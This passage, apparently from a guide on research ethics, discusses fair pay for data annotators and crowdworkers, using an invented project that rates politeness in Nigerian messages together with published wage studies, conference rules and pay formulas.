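*GENDIS* (2026) gives an example of what annotators in Nigeria earn. It recruited annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria to judge how YouTube comments talk about gender, and paid them a daily rate that differed by country: about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria (₦11,775) and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya. The table uses the exchange rate implied by the Nigerian figures, roughly ₦1,370 to the dollar, and leaves out platform fees.

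| Standard | Hourly rate | Each annotator | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian legal minimum | $0.30 | $1.25 | $15 |
| *GENDIS* pay in Nigeria, assuming an eight-hour day | $1.08 | $4.50 | $54 |
| Living wage in Lagos (invented estimate) | $1.70 | $7 | $85 |
| Median earnings on Mechanical Turk (2017) | $2 | $8 | $100 |
| US federal minimum | $7.25 | $30 | $363 |
| Prolific's minimum | $8 | $33 | $400 |
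| Prolific's recommended rate | $12 | $50 | $600 |
| US living wage used by Díaz and colleagues | $25 | $104 | $1,250 |

An hour at Prolific's recommended rate pays about as much as a 40-hour week at Nigeria's minimum wage. The minimum wage is also a poor guide to what educated Nigerians earn. Six days of work for *GENDIS* paid as much as a month at the minimum wage, and most of the politeness team's annotators have degrees.

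All the options in the table are small expenses by the standards of a university grant, and the most expensive costs less than many researchers spend on a conference trip. For a project of this size, the choice between 30 cents and $12 an hour depends more on what the team thinks it owes people than on what it can afford. But for a project with 50,000 hours of work, the difference would be nearly $600,000.

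### Whose country counts

The Code of Ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to respect "the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work is carried out". For annotators in Lagos, that means the Nigerian rate. The checklist that authors must attach to every paper (NeurIPS, 2026) cites the Code, but its guidance calls for "at least the minimum wage in the country of the data collector". If the data collector is the research team, an American team owes $7.25 an hour. The phrase could also mean the worker who gathers or labels the data, in which case the two texts agree, but few readers would take it that way. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook repeats the Code's wording and lists penalties for violations, which can include revoking a paper's publication. An American team that paid its Nigerian annotators $2 an hour would comply with the Code and the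 handbook, but arguably not with the checklist.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main NLP conferences, gives no figure for fair pay and leaves the choice to authors. Its checklist includes questions about whether pay is adequate given, for example, where participants live, and how authors decided that the wage was fair.

The main argument for basing pay on the worker's country is that people spend their wages where they live. If prices in Lagos were a quarter of American prices, $3 there would buy what $12 buys in Ohio. Paying this way also lets researchers in poorer countries hire their neighbours at ordinary local wages. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) call this the cost-of-living model, and say that researchers still most often pay crowdworkers a flat rate, mainly because it is convenient.

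Those who favour basing pay on the requester's country can answer that the labels are worth the same to the requester wherever the annotator lives. Some of an annotator's main costs, such as a laptop or a phone, are hardly lower where local prices are low. Basing pay on the worker's country also gives requesters a reason to hire where workers are least protected, even though the standard is meant to protect them. Under this rule, a company that needs English sentences labelled could hire Americans at $7.25 an hour or Nigerians at 30 cents.

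Much of the disagreement is about whether fair pay depends on what the worker can buy with it or on what the requester would owe a local worker for the same job. If the politeness team added 12 Americans to rate the same messages, paying them $12 an hour and the Nigerians $1.70 would give each group a roughly livable rate, but the Americans would earn about seven times as much for identical work for the same employer. The unequal pay would also spoil the experiment, since any difference in the ratings might come from the pay.

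Real projects have compromised in different ways. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech on Twitter, paid between $5 and $24 an hour after tax, depending on country of residence, education and experience. *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024), which includes new data in Ethiopian languages, paid about $6 an hour, close to what people with a master's degree earn in Ethiopia. This is a fifth standard, the local professional wage, and it suits well-educated annotators who could be doing other skilled work. The Kenyan speech project *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) paid every role above Kenya's minimum wage, with transcribers earning about $38 an hour and speakers $16 per validated hour of recording. A validated hour takes more than an hour to produce, so speakers earned less than $16 for each hour they worked.

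Paying at least the higher of the two countries' minimum wages avoids the worst results of both positions. If a Nigerian university hired annotators in Texas, following only the requester's country's minimum would allow 30 cents an hour. Under the higher minimum, the university would have to pay at least $7.25, as would an American university hiring in Lagos. This rule also satisfies either reading of the NeurIPS requirement. The added cost falls on large projects in poor countries with funding from rich ones, where it can multiply the budget several times over.

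### Ukraine's minimum and an invented $25

Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser (2025) had a limited grant for *CROSSNEWS-UA*, and they based their pay rates on Ukraine's minimum wage at the time, $1.12 an hour. They hired crowdworkers on the platform Toloka to compare 500 pairs of news articles, with at least one article in each pair in Ukrainian, and to say whether the two matched on who, what, where and when. Three workers judged each pair and wrote a short explanation.

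They paid $0.26 for an accepted pair, which took 9.06 minutes on average. That is $1.72 an hour, about 50% above the minimum. They also paid $0.15 for answers that lost the majority vote but came with a useful comment, where many requesters would have paid nothing. If those answers took as long as the rest, workers earned $0.99 an hour for them, which is below the minimum. The project's spending implies roughly 870 such payments, compared with about 1,250 for accepted work. Total pay came to less than $500.

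Whether $1.12 was the right minimum depends on where the workers lived. The researchers selected them by language skills, so a Ukrainian speaker who qualified for the Polish pairs could easily have been living in Warsaw, where the legal minimum is several times higher. The researchers work at a university in Munich, so under the requester's-country rule they would have owed Germany's minimum of above €12 an hour, more than ten times as much as $1.12.

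The $25 in the table comes from a hypothetical example. Díaz and colleagues filled in their own questionnaire for a project in which annotators rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity on an imaginary platform that guarantees a living wage. They assume, among other things, that good pay makes annotators more likely to think through difficult cases. The example illustrates a careful answer to the pay question, but it isn't evidence that real projects pay this much. At $25 an hour, the labelling by Dementieva and colleagues, which took around 320 hours, would have cost about $8,000. At that rate, the amount they actually spent would have paid for labels on about 30 pairs of articles instead of 500.

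### The case for a floor

Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) reported that workers on Mechanical Turk earned less than $2 an hour on average, and that the most active fifth of workers did about 80% of the tasks. They disputed the idea that these workers are hobbyists earning pocket money. A typical task went to someone who worked on the site for many hours a week, even if a typical account might belong to someone who had only tried it briefly.

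*Responsible Research with Crowds* (Silberman et al., 2018) urges researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage. *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, by Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock, illustrates the problem of underpayment with a fictional worker, Dana, who has rent due and accepts a "ten minute" survey for $1. The survey takes nearly half an hour, so the pay works out to about $2 an hour instead of the $6 implied by the time estimate. The next morning Dana finds that the researcher has rejected the work without explanation and will pay nothing.

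Dana's story shows why bargaining does not fix low pay. The requester sets both the price and the time estimate, and the worker learns the true hourly rate only after finishing. Workers cannot negotiate, and requesters who pay properly get no visible credit for it. A shared wage floor would address this by promising everyone the same minimum. Johnston and colleagues built a prototype website, the Crowdsourcing Wage Pledge, where academics can commit to a minimum hourly wage for a particular project. In surveys in 2018 and 2021, they found that most academic users of crowdsourcing would be willing to commit publicly. It is easy to say this in a survey, though, and they also say that wages had not risen meaningfully despite growing awareness of the problem. They did not want researchers to leave Mechanical Turk, since that would only hurt people who needed the income.

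### Objections and replies

Many economists would point out that workers accept these tasks freely. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, estimated that the median reservation wage on Mechanical Turk, the lowest pay at which someone will still work, was $1.38 an hour. They offered workers a simple clicking task, lowered the payment as the work went on, and recorded when people stopped. A worker with that reservation wage who earns $2 an hour is better off than without the job, but may lose it if a floor of $7.25 leads the requester to post less work. This objection to a pay floor is stronger now than it was in 2010, because a requester can use a language model for a simple labelling task for a few dollars instead of hiring a crowd.

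A reservation wage measures how good someone's alternatives are. Someone who is ill, has no childcare and owes rent on Friday will accept very little, but accepting $2 an hour shows only that it is better than nothing. A deal can benefit both parties and still be unfair to one of them. The objection that higher pay could mean less work is more serious, but its force depends on the project. A company labelling millions of product photos may well automate if the price goes up, but the politeness team needs 50 hours of work from Nigerian readers and will hire the same 12 people at $2 or $12 an hour.

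Reservation wages also vary with the platform and the task. *Unlocking Insights into Prolific* (Aksoy and Nevo, 2025) related participants' reservation wages to their social and economic characteristics. According to Prolific, the results suggest practical minimums of about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for half-hour studies, because most people expect a higher hourly rate for a longer study. Someone who accepted Horton and Chilton's premise and wanted to pay Prolific participants what they would freely accept would now have to offer more than Prolific recommends.

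Research ethics boards often worry that high pay can be an undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people lie to qualify or ignore risks that would otherwise make them refuse. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, which is about collecting images of people, note that money may look like inducement when someone takes part out of economic vulnerability and against their own best interests. They mention a case in which an effort to reduce racial bias in data involved soliciting homeless people of colour. IDR's *Why we need to pay research participants* (2022), an article from India, discusses both this worry and the risk of exploiting poor participants by underpaying them.

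Inducement is a good reason for caution about high pay when the work is harmful. An annotator in Lagos who could earn a week's wages in an hour by viewing images of abuse may well accept against their own interests. But inducement is a weak reason to pay little for reading messages about second-hand furniture, which carries hardly any risk. If researchers applied the argument generally, they would pay poor people less because they are poor, which does nothing to relieve the pressure on them. The worry about lying is more practical. If a job is open only to Nigerians and pays many times the local wage, people elsewhere have a reason to pretend to be Nigerian, which would make the politeness ratings less reliable. The obvious solution is better screening, which takes time.

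A third group of objections concerns the effects on people outside the deal. At $12 an hour, a full-time annotator in Nigeria would earn about ₦2.85 million a month, 40 times the minimum wage. A large project paying that much for years could draw teachers or nurses away from work that their communities need more, though a few hours of rating messages could not. Uniform rates also hurt researchers with little money. With $200, a master's student in Lagos could buy about 2,000 ratings at $12 an hour, or about 14,000 at $1.70. If reviewers came to expect American rates everywhere, only foreign universities might be able to afford research on Nigerian languages. This is the best argument for letting pay depend on the worker's country, at least when requester and worker live in the same place, and the higher-of-two rule already allows for it.

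Some evidence suggests that workers are fairly content. Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Ethical to Use Mechanical Turk for Behavioral Research?*, surveyed 4,094 American workers on the site, sampled to be representative. The workers' finances looked much like those of the general population. The vast majority did not find the work stressful or the requesters abusive, and respondents said they would not give up the flexibility of the work for less than $25 an hour. Workers on the Ukrainian news project rated it 4.98 out of 5 on Toloka, whose ratings cover pay, task design and how quickly organisers respond.

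These results deserve weight because they come from the workers themselves, and they are evidence against the view that the whole workforce is desperate. Several of the survey's researchers worked for CloudResearch, a company that sells access to research participants, although the sampling method was sound. The survey also covered only current American workers, so it leaves out those who quit and workers in Nigeria. The Toloka score probably rates the project against others on Toloka, so a well-organised task paying $1.72 an hour can score near the top. Workers can be satisfied with a requester and still earn less than they need to live on. The flexibility that workers value at $25 an hour is a benefit of working from home on their own schedule, and it does not oblige them to accept $2.

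### Whether higher pay produces better labels

If better pay produced better data, requesters would raise pay out of self-interest, and most of this dispute would disappear. Comparing existing datasets cannot show whether it does. In *GENDIS*, the annotators in India earned the least and agreed with each other the most (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 on the final labels, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria). But the comments also differed between countries, and many of the Nigerian ones were ambiguous. Only experiments that assign pay at random can separate its effect from those of other differences.

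In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) describe one of the first experiments on how pay affects crowd work. They had 611 workers on Mechanical Turk put sets of traffic-camera images into chronological order. Some got only a small payment for showing up, and others got 1, 5 or 10 cents per set. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but not more accurately. Higher pay didn't improve accuracy in a second experiment with word puzzles either. Mason and Watts suggested that people judge what their work is worth by what they are offered, so workers paid 10 cents felt no better rewarded than those paid 1 cent.

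Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, offered workers a bonus for good work on several tasks, including proofreading. The bonus raised quality only on tasks where more effort improves the result, such as finding spelling mistakes, and only when it was large enough for workers to care about. They also found signs that workers treat all pay on Mechanical Turk as partly conditional on quality, since a requester can always reject bad work. This may partly explain why a higher flat rate adds so little accuracy, since workers on low pay are already trying to avoid rejection.

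Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) varied pay for workers in the United States and India and measured data quality by how consistently the workers answered questionnaires. Better-paid workers gave better data in India, but pay made no difference to data quality in the United States. Workers said pay was their main reason for taking part.

More recent work links pay to attrition, meaning people starting a task but not finishing it. Prolific cites a 2023 experiment by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, run on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk, in which higher pay meaningfully reduced attrition and improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. Prolific has a commercial interest in researchers paying enough to keep its participants, and may be less likely to cite null results. But the finding is consistent with a claim Prolific takes from Aksoy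 and Nevo, that low pay attracts a narrower range of participants. A study can get careful answers from everyone who stays and still be misleading if the people who could not afford to take part would have answered differently.

In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) let data-entry workers choose between a piece rate and a fixed hourly wage that Herbst set at random. Herbst found moral hazard, meaning that people produce less when their pay no longer depends on output, and adverse selection, meaning that the hourly wage disproportionately attracts less productive workers. These effects are a reason to be careful with hourly pay, at least for work whose output is easy to count. Requesters can still pay well by setting a high piece rate.

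The experiments suggest that pay mostly affects how much work people do, who takes part and who stays. Its effect on accuracy is smaller and depends on the task. Nearly all of these studies used tasks with right answers or standard questionnaires, but politeness ratings have no answer key. The politeness team can reasonably expect better pay to bring a wider range of Nigerians and fewer half-finished batches. It has little reason to expect more accurate ratings at $12 than at $8, and it shouldn't justify its rate that way. The team would have to decide what rate is fair even if workers labeled just as well for 30 cents.

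### The team's decision

The team chooses $12 an hour. It first rules out rates below its estimate of a living wage in Lagos. It then rules out rates below $7.25, because the NeurIPS checklist can be read as requiring at least that much and because the whole job would cost only $363 at that rate. Paying $12 costs another $237, but the team can then offer the same rate to American annotators if it adds them later, and most of its annotators will probably earn more than they would elsewhere for a few hours of work.

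The Nigerian linguist's one reservation is that the rate will attract impostors. The team agrees to add screening questions that are easy for people who live in Nigeria and hard for others. Both linguists agree that they would choose differently for a two-year project with 50,000 hours of labelling. They would start from what graduates earn in Lagos, ask local colleagues what a fair rate would be, and spend some of the savings on more annotators from the north.

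The reasons go into the data statement while everyone remembers them:

We aim to pay all annotators US$12 an hour. This is above the US federal minimum wage ($7.25) and far above both the Nigerian minimum (about $0.30) and our estimate of a living wage in Lagos (about $1.70). We chose one rate for all countries so that annotators who do the same work earn the same amount.

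## Turning an hourly rate into a price per item

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per item, so the politeness team has to convert its rate of $12 an hour into a price per rating. That price depends on how long a rating takes. The team has so far assumed 30 seconds, based on the two linguists timing themselves on a few dozen messages, which gives a price of 10 cents. If annotators need 90 seconds instead, they would earn $4 an hour at that price, a third of what the data statement promises.

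Silberman and colleagues describe a researcher who learns only after posting a task that even expert workers take twice as long as expected. They consider this unsurprising because workers often find task instructions unclear. The instructions are clear to the people who wrote them, so timing those people is a poor way to estimate how long workers will take.

### Timing the work

The team runs a pilot, a small paid trial in which people like the eventual annotators use the real guidelines and rating page. Ten people living in Nigeria read the guidelines and rate 40 messages each. The team pays them by the hour because it has not yet set a price per message. Their average times per message (invented, like the rest of the project) are 55, 62, 70, 78, 86, 94, 105, 118, 130 and 210 seconds. The median is 90 seconds, three times the linguists' figure.

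The 210-second average is suspicious. The log shows that this person spent 68 minutes on one message, and when the team asks, they learn that she had gone to lunch with the page open. Without that message, she averaged about 110 seconds. Idle tabs like this one can distort a mean badly. Her lunch raises the mean of the ten times from 91 seconds to 101, while the median stays at 90.

Recorded times can also be too long because workers accept several tasks at once to stop others taking them, then do them one by one. Hara and colleagues found overlapping tasks in the logs of 61% of the Mechanical Turk workers they studied. But deleting every long time would underpay people for the hardest messages, since one that mixes English, Pidgin and sarcasm may really take four minutes.

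Time estimates can be wrong even after careful piloting. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, aimed to pay $12 an hour for two tasks on Mechanical Turk. The first task was to mark every mention of two people or things in a document. Kummerfeld refined the page over several trial rounds, estimated that the task took three minutes, and paid 60 cents. Four workers who reviewed it on a website for rating requesters reported earning $7.88, $11.25, $12.93 and $14.59 an hour. The second task was to score the sentiment of ten short texts, with an estimate of four minutes and pay of 80 cents. Three reviewers reported earning $22.15, $48.00 and $50.53 an hour, which means the fastest must have finished in under a minute.

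The pilot also changes the team's plan. At 90 seconds a message, 500 messages take each annotator 12.5 hours, not four. People tend to expect a higher hourly rate for longer work, and the team needs all 12 annotators to finish, so it raises its rate to $15 an hour.

### The formula

The price of an item is the hourly rate multiplied by the time the item takes, plus an allowance for the time that nobody pays for:

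> price per item = hourly rate × seconds per item ÷ 3,600 × (1 + unpaid share)

The unpaid share is unpaid time divided by paid time. Unpaid time includes searching for tasks, waiting for pages to load and starting tasks that turn out to be broken. In a 2015 survey of crowdworkers, cited by Denton and colleagues, Berg found that workers spent 18 minutes on unpaid work for every paid hour, an unpaid share of 0.3.

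At $15 an hour and 90 seconds per rating, each politeness rating comes to $0.375 ($15 × 90 ÷ 3,600). Multiplying by 1.3 gives $0.4875, which the team rounds up to $0.49. The 6,000 ratings then cost $2,940 before platform fees.

Running the formula backwards gives a worker's effective hourly pay, which is earnings divided by all the time the work took, including unpaid time. An annotator who needs 130 seconds per message completes about 27.7 an hour and earns $13.57 for each hour of rating, or $10.44 after dividing by 1.3 to count the unpaid time. The same calculation works on other projects' published prices. With an unpaid share of 0.3, the Ukrainian news project's $1.72 an hour drops to $1.32, still above the $1.12 minimum its researchers used as a guide.

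### Measured earnings and unpaid time

The often-quoted figure of $2 an hour comes from Hara and colleagues, who used logs from a browser plugin that workers had installed to see their own hourly pay. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plugin recorded when each worker accepted a task and when they submitted it or returned it (gave it up without pay).

The researchers then had to decide what counted as working time, and they tried three definitions:

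| What counts as working time | Median worker's hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Every task from acceptance to submission or return, added up | $1.77 |
| The same, counting overlapping tasks only once | $2.11 |
| The same, plus gaps of up to a minute between tasks | $1.99 |

The choice makes little difference, since all three come to about $2.

Moss and colleagues, who also ran the representative survey of American workers, call the $2 figure an outlier. They argue that a median hides real income. If someone does nine tasks for $1 each and one for $20, the median task paid $1, but the average was $2.90. The objection is fair for a median taken over tasks, such as the $2.54 an hour that Hara and colleagues also report and that Kummerfeld quotes as what workers earn. It does not apply to the $2 figure, because Hara and colleagues divided each worker's total pay by their total time before taking the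 median across workers, so a $20 task counts in full.

Moss and colleagues made their own estimate from 26 million completed tasks in the database of CloudResearch, their employer. Mean pay was $5.48 an hour in late 2015 and $6.85 by the end of 2019. The gap between these figures and $2 seems to come mainly from averaging over tasks instead of workers. Hara and colleagues' mean over tasks was $5.66, almost the same as the CloudResearch figure for late 2015, when the period covered by most of their logs began.

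Averaging over tasks makes pay look higher because a task of a few seconds counts as much as one that takes an hour. Suppose a worker spends one minute on a 50-cent task, a rate of $30 an hour, and the next 59 minutes on a task that pays $1. The average over the two tasks is about $15.50 an hour, but the worker has made $1.50 in that hour. The average over workers is the right one for judging whether somebody can live on the work. The CloudResearch figures also leave out time between tasks and cover only studies that researchers ran through the company. In Hara and colleagues' logs, surveys paid much better than most work, with a median of $4.88 an hour, compared with $1.26 for content creation, which was mostly transcription.

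The weakest part of Hara and colleagues' study is its estimate of the time lost to returned tasks, which they rank as the biggest cause of unpaid work. Workers returned 12.8% of tasks and spent 45,778 hours on them, compared with 98,202 hours on tasks they submitted. However, the median returned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean 371 seconds, so a few very long ones make up most of the total. Many of these were probably tabs that workers had left open. The researchers removed the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks for this reason but kept every returned one. If each returned task had taken the median time, the total would be about 3,500 hours.

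Correcting this would still leave the wages low. The workers earned roughly $256,000 in total, or about $2.60 an hour if only the time on submitted tasks is counted. The estimate is also uncertain because, as Hara and colleagues note, very experienced workers may not have installed the plugin, and those workers may earn more.

Newer evidence supports an unpaid share of about 0.3. According to Díaz and colleagues, *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) found that median pay on Mechanical Turk was $3.76 an hour before counting daily unpaid work and $2.83 after. That implies about 20 unpaid minutes per paid hour, close to Berg's 18.

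All these figures come from marketplaces of very short tasks, where workers looked for new jobs many times a day. An annotator on the politeness project searches once and then has over 12 hours of work, so 0.3 is probably generous. It costs the team $690 more than no allowance would. The team keeps it because it has no measurement of its own, and because an allowance that is too high does less harm than one that is too low. A requester posting two-minute surveys should treat 0.3 as a minimum.

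Old wage figures can also do harm when requesters use them to decide what to pay. Silberman and colleagues reported that workers who answered a survey in 2008–09 earned less than $2 an hour on average. Other researchers cited this figure to justify paying similar wages, and the team has since asked people to stop citing it.

### Annotators who need longer than the median

A price based on the median time pays about half the annotators less than the target. The team considers three ways to fix this. It could base the price on a slower time, such as the 130 seconds the slowest person in the pilot took. It could drop piece rates and pay $15 for every hour, including time that piece rates leave unpaid. Or it could keep the median price and pay a bonus to anyone whose effective hourly pay falls below $15. The table assumes that the 12 annotators work at about the same speeds as the ten people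 in the pilot.

| Method | Cost of 6,000 ratings | Pay per hour at 55 seconds | At 90 seconds | At 130 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median price ($0.49) | $2,940 | $24.67 | $15.08 | $10.44 |
| Slowest person's price ($0.71) | $4,260 | $35.75 | $21.85 | $15.12 |
| Hourly pay | $2,950 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Median price plus individual bonuses | $3,280 | $24.67 | $15.08 | $15 |

Salminen and colleagues distinguish two ideas of fairness. If fairness means the same pay for the same output, the first two methods are fair and the other two are not. If it means the same pay for the same time, only hourly pay is fair. They point out that time matters most to workers who get a major part of their income from this work, since they need a certain amount per hour to live on.

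Hourly pay protects slow annotators at almost no extra cost, but it needs a platform that can track hours reliably, and Herbst found that people tend to produce less under it. Setting the price per item to suit the slowest annotator costs 45% more than using the median price, and half of the extra money goes to people who were already earning more than $15 an hour. It also rewards the fastest annotators most, and with politeness ratings the team cannot tell from speed alone whether someone reads quickly or skims.

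Individual bonuses cost about $340 on top of the median price and go only to people who would otherwise earn less than $15 an hour. But they weaken the incentive to work quickly, since anyone slower than the median gets $15 an hour however long they take. Someone could also leave the page open to collect a larger bonus. The team chooses bonuses because it has 12 annotators and can ask them about odd times, as it did in the pilot. A requester with 5,000 anonymous workers could not do that, and might do better to base its price on a somewhat slower time than the median, such as the time within which three-quarters of its pilot group finished.

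The team also has to decide how many messages to put in one task. If every message is a separate task, annotators lose time between tasks. If a task has 50 messages, someone who has to stop after 40 may get nothing for an hour's work. The team puts ten in each task, which pays $4.90 and takes a typical annotator 15 minutes.

### Checking pay once the work begins

The team uses each annotator's first 50 ratings to check the pilot's time estimate. If the typical time has risen to 100 seconds, the price should have been $0.54, and the team owes about 5 cents for every rating so far. *Fair payment*, advice from Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for crowdworkers, recommends sending bonuses based on the mean or median time, in case a few workers are unusually slow. This corrects the price for the group, but an annotator who takes 130 seconds would still make only about $11.50 an hour at $0.54,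 so the team adds its individual bonuses.

Researchers can also use bonuses to correct low pay after a study has finished. In Brookings' *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?*, Williamson describes learning how little survey respondents had earned, then paying all of them, about 1,400 people, a bonus to bring them up to $10 an hour. Williamson estimates that raising the pay for a three-minute survey from 20 to 50 cents for 800 people costs only $240.

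On Mechanical Turk, requesters had to send such bonuses one at a time or use command-line tools, which Silberman and colleagues say only a minority could manage. Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019), in *Fair Work*, automated the job with a script that a requester added to the task page in a single line. It worked in three steps:

1. The script asked workers how long the task had taken them.
2. It combined their answers into one estimate of the working time.
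3. If the posted price fell short of a minimum wage for that time, it paid the workers the difference as a bonus.

Asking workers how long a task took avoids the problem of idle tabs, since someone who stopped for lunch can leave that time out. But workers may exaggerate to get a larger bonus. Combining many answers limits what one dishonest worker can gain, but does not help if everybody rounds up. In Whiting and colleagues' evaluations, workers' reports came close to the times the researchers observed, and the system estimated the right payment more accurately than requesters did. It is less clear whether reports would stay honest among people who had used the script for months and knew exactly how their answers affected their pay.

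The script can no longer run because it depended on Mechanical Turk. Any requester can still copy the method by asking workers at the end of each task how long it took and comparing the median answer with the recorded times. Prolific already does part of this when it flags underpaid studies.

*TurkScanner* (2019) predicts a task's hourly pay before a worker accepts it. Its developers collected accurate working times through a browser extension and trained a model on them to estimate how long a new task would take. Tools like this help workers avoid low-paying tasks, but those with few alternatives may take them anyway.

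Ethics review and platform deadlines can get in the way of correcting pay. When Mechanical Turk closed, Purdue University (2026) let researchers with exempt studies (low-risk ones that skip full review) move to Prolific without submitting a modification, unless the move changed participants' compensation. A team that expects to adjust its price would save time by asking its ethics review board to approve the formula and bonuses in advance. According to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026), Amazon gave Mechanical Turk requesters until October 30, 2026 to pay bonuses. Transaction records remain available until January 28, 2027, so anyone who wants to work out what they paid in past studies will need to download them before then.

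### Screening tests and approval thresholds

The formula covers only people who get the job, but some unpaid work happens before that. The politeness team wants screening questions to keep out impostors. If 40 people each spend five minutes on the questions and 12 get the job, the other 28 have done what Kummerfeld counts as unpaid labour. Paying all 40 applicants $1.25 costs $50. The payment might attract a few more impostors, but that is better than taking more than two hours of free work from honest applicants.

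New workers also had less access to better-paid tasks, because requesters on Mechanical Turk often required a certain number of approved tasks to ensure quality. About 19% of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' data had such a threshold, and their median pay was $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all tasks. Kummerfeld found that thresholds of 5,000 approved tasks or more were common in the advice that Amazon, researchers and workers gave to requesters. So a new worker had to do thousands of badly paid tasks, which Kummerfeld calls qualification labour, before most of the better ones became available.

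It is uncertain how long workers took to reach 5,000 approved tasks. Workers posting on Reddit reported anything from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. Kummerfeld describes this as 2.25 months of full-time effort, but the calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or about 200 hours in all. The estimate rests on a few forum threads, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. Even 100 hours at $2.54 an hour would earn a worker only about $250, compared with $1,500 at the politeness team's rate. A requester who pays $15 an hour but accepts only workers with 5,000 approved tasks is relying on other requesters having paid them far less.

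Kummerfeld then tested whether the thresholds were justified. US workers in 15 groups, sorted by how many tasks they had completed and what percentage requesters had approved, did the two tasks described earlier. Approval rate mattered a lot, with workers below 99% doing consistently worse on both tasks. The number of approved tasks mattered less. Among workers at 99% or above, those with more experience were better at marking mentions, but on sentiment the least and most experienced groups did well while those in between did worse. In a follow-up on the harder task, 60 of 92 workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate met the quality standard.

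With about 15 people per group, one person's result moves a group's score by nearly seven percentage points, so the finer patterns are weak evidence. The study does support Kummerfeld's main recommendation to drop the threshold on completed tasks or test how low it can go. But Kummerfeld acknowledges that relying on a stricter approval percentage instead makes workers more vulnerable to requesters who reject work unfairly. For example, a worker with 100 completed tasks falls below 99% after two rejections.

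A better option is to open a short paid task to nearly everyone and then invite those who did well to do the rest. Kummerfeld recommends this but warns that it may produce a biased sample for subjective tasks. If the politeness team kept only people whose ratings matched the linguists', it would lose the differences it wants to study. So it accepts anyone who shows they understood the guidelines and the scale.

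### Rejected work

If a requester rejects 5% of a worker's answers, the worker is not paid for the time spent on them, so a price meant to yield $15 an hour yields $14.25, even when the rest of the calculation is right.

In Berg's survey, 94% of crowdworkers had at some point had work rejected or gone unpaid. Workers in Moss and colleagues' survey reported a median rejection rate of 1% and a mean of 5.7%, and in Hara and colleagues' logs, requesters rejected 0.6% of the tasks with a recorded decision. These figures can all be true, because someone who has done thousands of tasks will almost certainly have had one rejected, even if rejection is rare.

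A rejection harms a worker more by lowering their approval rate, which determines the tasks they can take, than by withholding pay. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may return tasks they are unsure about to protect that rate. If so, fear of rejection adds unpaid time that the rejection figures don't include.

The politeness team therefore decides to pay for every rating made in good faith, including those that disagree with the other two. If it finds someone clicking at random, it will stop offering them work and leave their ratings out of the dataset. The team can still reject work by mistake, and Silberman and colleagues advise requesters to reverse such rejections as well as pay for the work, so that the worker's record recovers.

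### The new budget

The team's costs now come to about $3,600: $2,940 for the ratings, about $340 for bonuses, $200 for the pilot, $90 for half an hour of paid training per annotator and $50 for screening. Platform fees are extra and vary. CloudResearch's platform, for example, charges a fee per response. If the fee were a third of what annotators receive, the project would cost about $4,800.

That is eight times the $600 the team expected to spend when it chose $12 an hour. Most of the increase comes from tripling the time estimate, and the higher rate and the unpaid share account for much of the rest. If the grant could not cover it, the team would collect ratings for fewer messages. The team updates the data statement with the $15 rate, the median time from the pilot and the allowance for unpaid time, and leaves a blank for annotators' actual earnings.

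## Paying expert annotators

The politeness team's budget of about $3,600 includes no pay for its two linguists, because both draw university salaries. The team now wants each of them to go through 600 messages and mark the words that make a message polite or rude. At four minutes a message, that is 40 hours of skilled work each. The pay standards that the team used for its crowdworkers don't help here, because they are based on a minimum wage, which doesn't account for training. Most linguists, physicians and tax lawyers already earn more than that.

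Researchers still use the minimum wage to justify expert pay. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether software can spot a single wrong fact in a medical answer, and paid three people $50 an hour to check a sample. They describe the rate as substantially above the minimum wage where the annotators lived. It is nearly seven times the US federal minimum, but whether it is good pay depends on the annotators' qualifications. Kwok and colleagues call them expert clinicians in the main text and people with biomedical training in the appendix, and they concede that licensed clinicians would have given a firmer result. The rate is generous for a medical student, but a primary care physician could get $130 to $170 an hour for reviewing AI output through Mercor, according to Built In.

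### Professional rates and lost earnings

A professional rate is what people with the same qualification earn for comparable work. Lost earnings are what an expert gives up by spending the time labelling. The two can differ a lot. A surgeon who labels scans on a train loses no income, while one who cancels a clinic loses a great deal. Professional rates are based on qualifications, so they can overpay for easy items that anyone could label. Paying for lost earnings leaves each expert no worse off, but it ties pay to past income, so two doctors labelling the same scans could earn very different amounts.

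Bangladeshi physicians who worked on *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, received 20 taka for each answer they wrote and 5 taka for each rating. This came to 400 to 600 taka an hour for writing answers and about 300 for rating them, with an overall average of 360 to 450 taka an hour, or roughly $3 to $4. The researchers compared this with the starting pay of a government doctor, which will be about 60,000 taka a month, or 346 taka an hour, once the 2026 national pay scale takes full effect.

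This is a much better justification than a multiple of the minimum wage, because a reader can check it. But the comparison is with a new recruit, so it may undervalue an experienced physician. The hourly figures also imply that a physician writes an answer in two to three minutes. If a careful answer takes five minutes, the hourly rate drops to 240 taka, well below the government doctor's pay.

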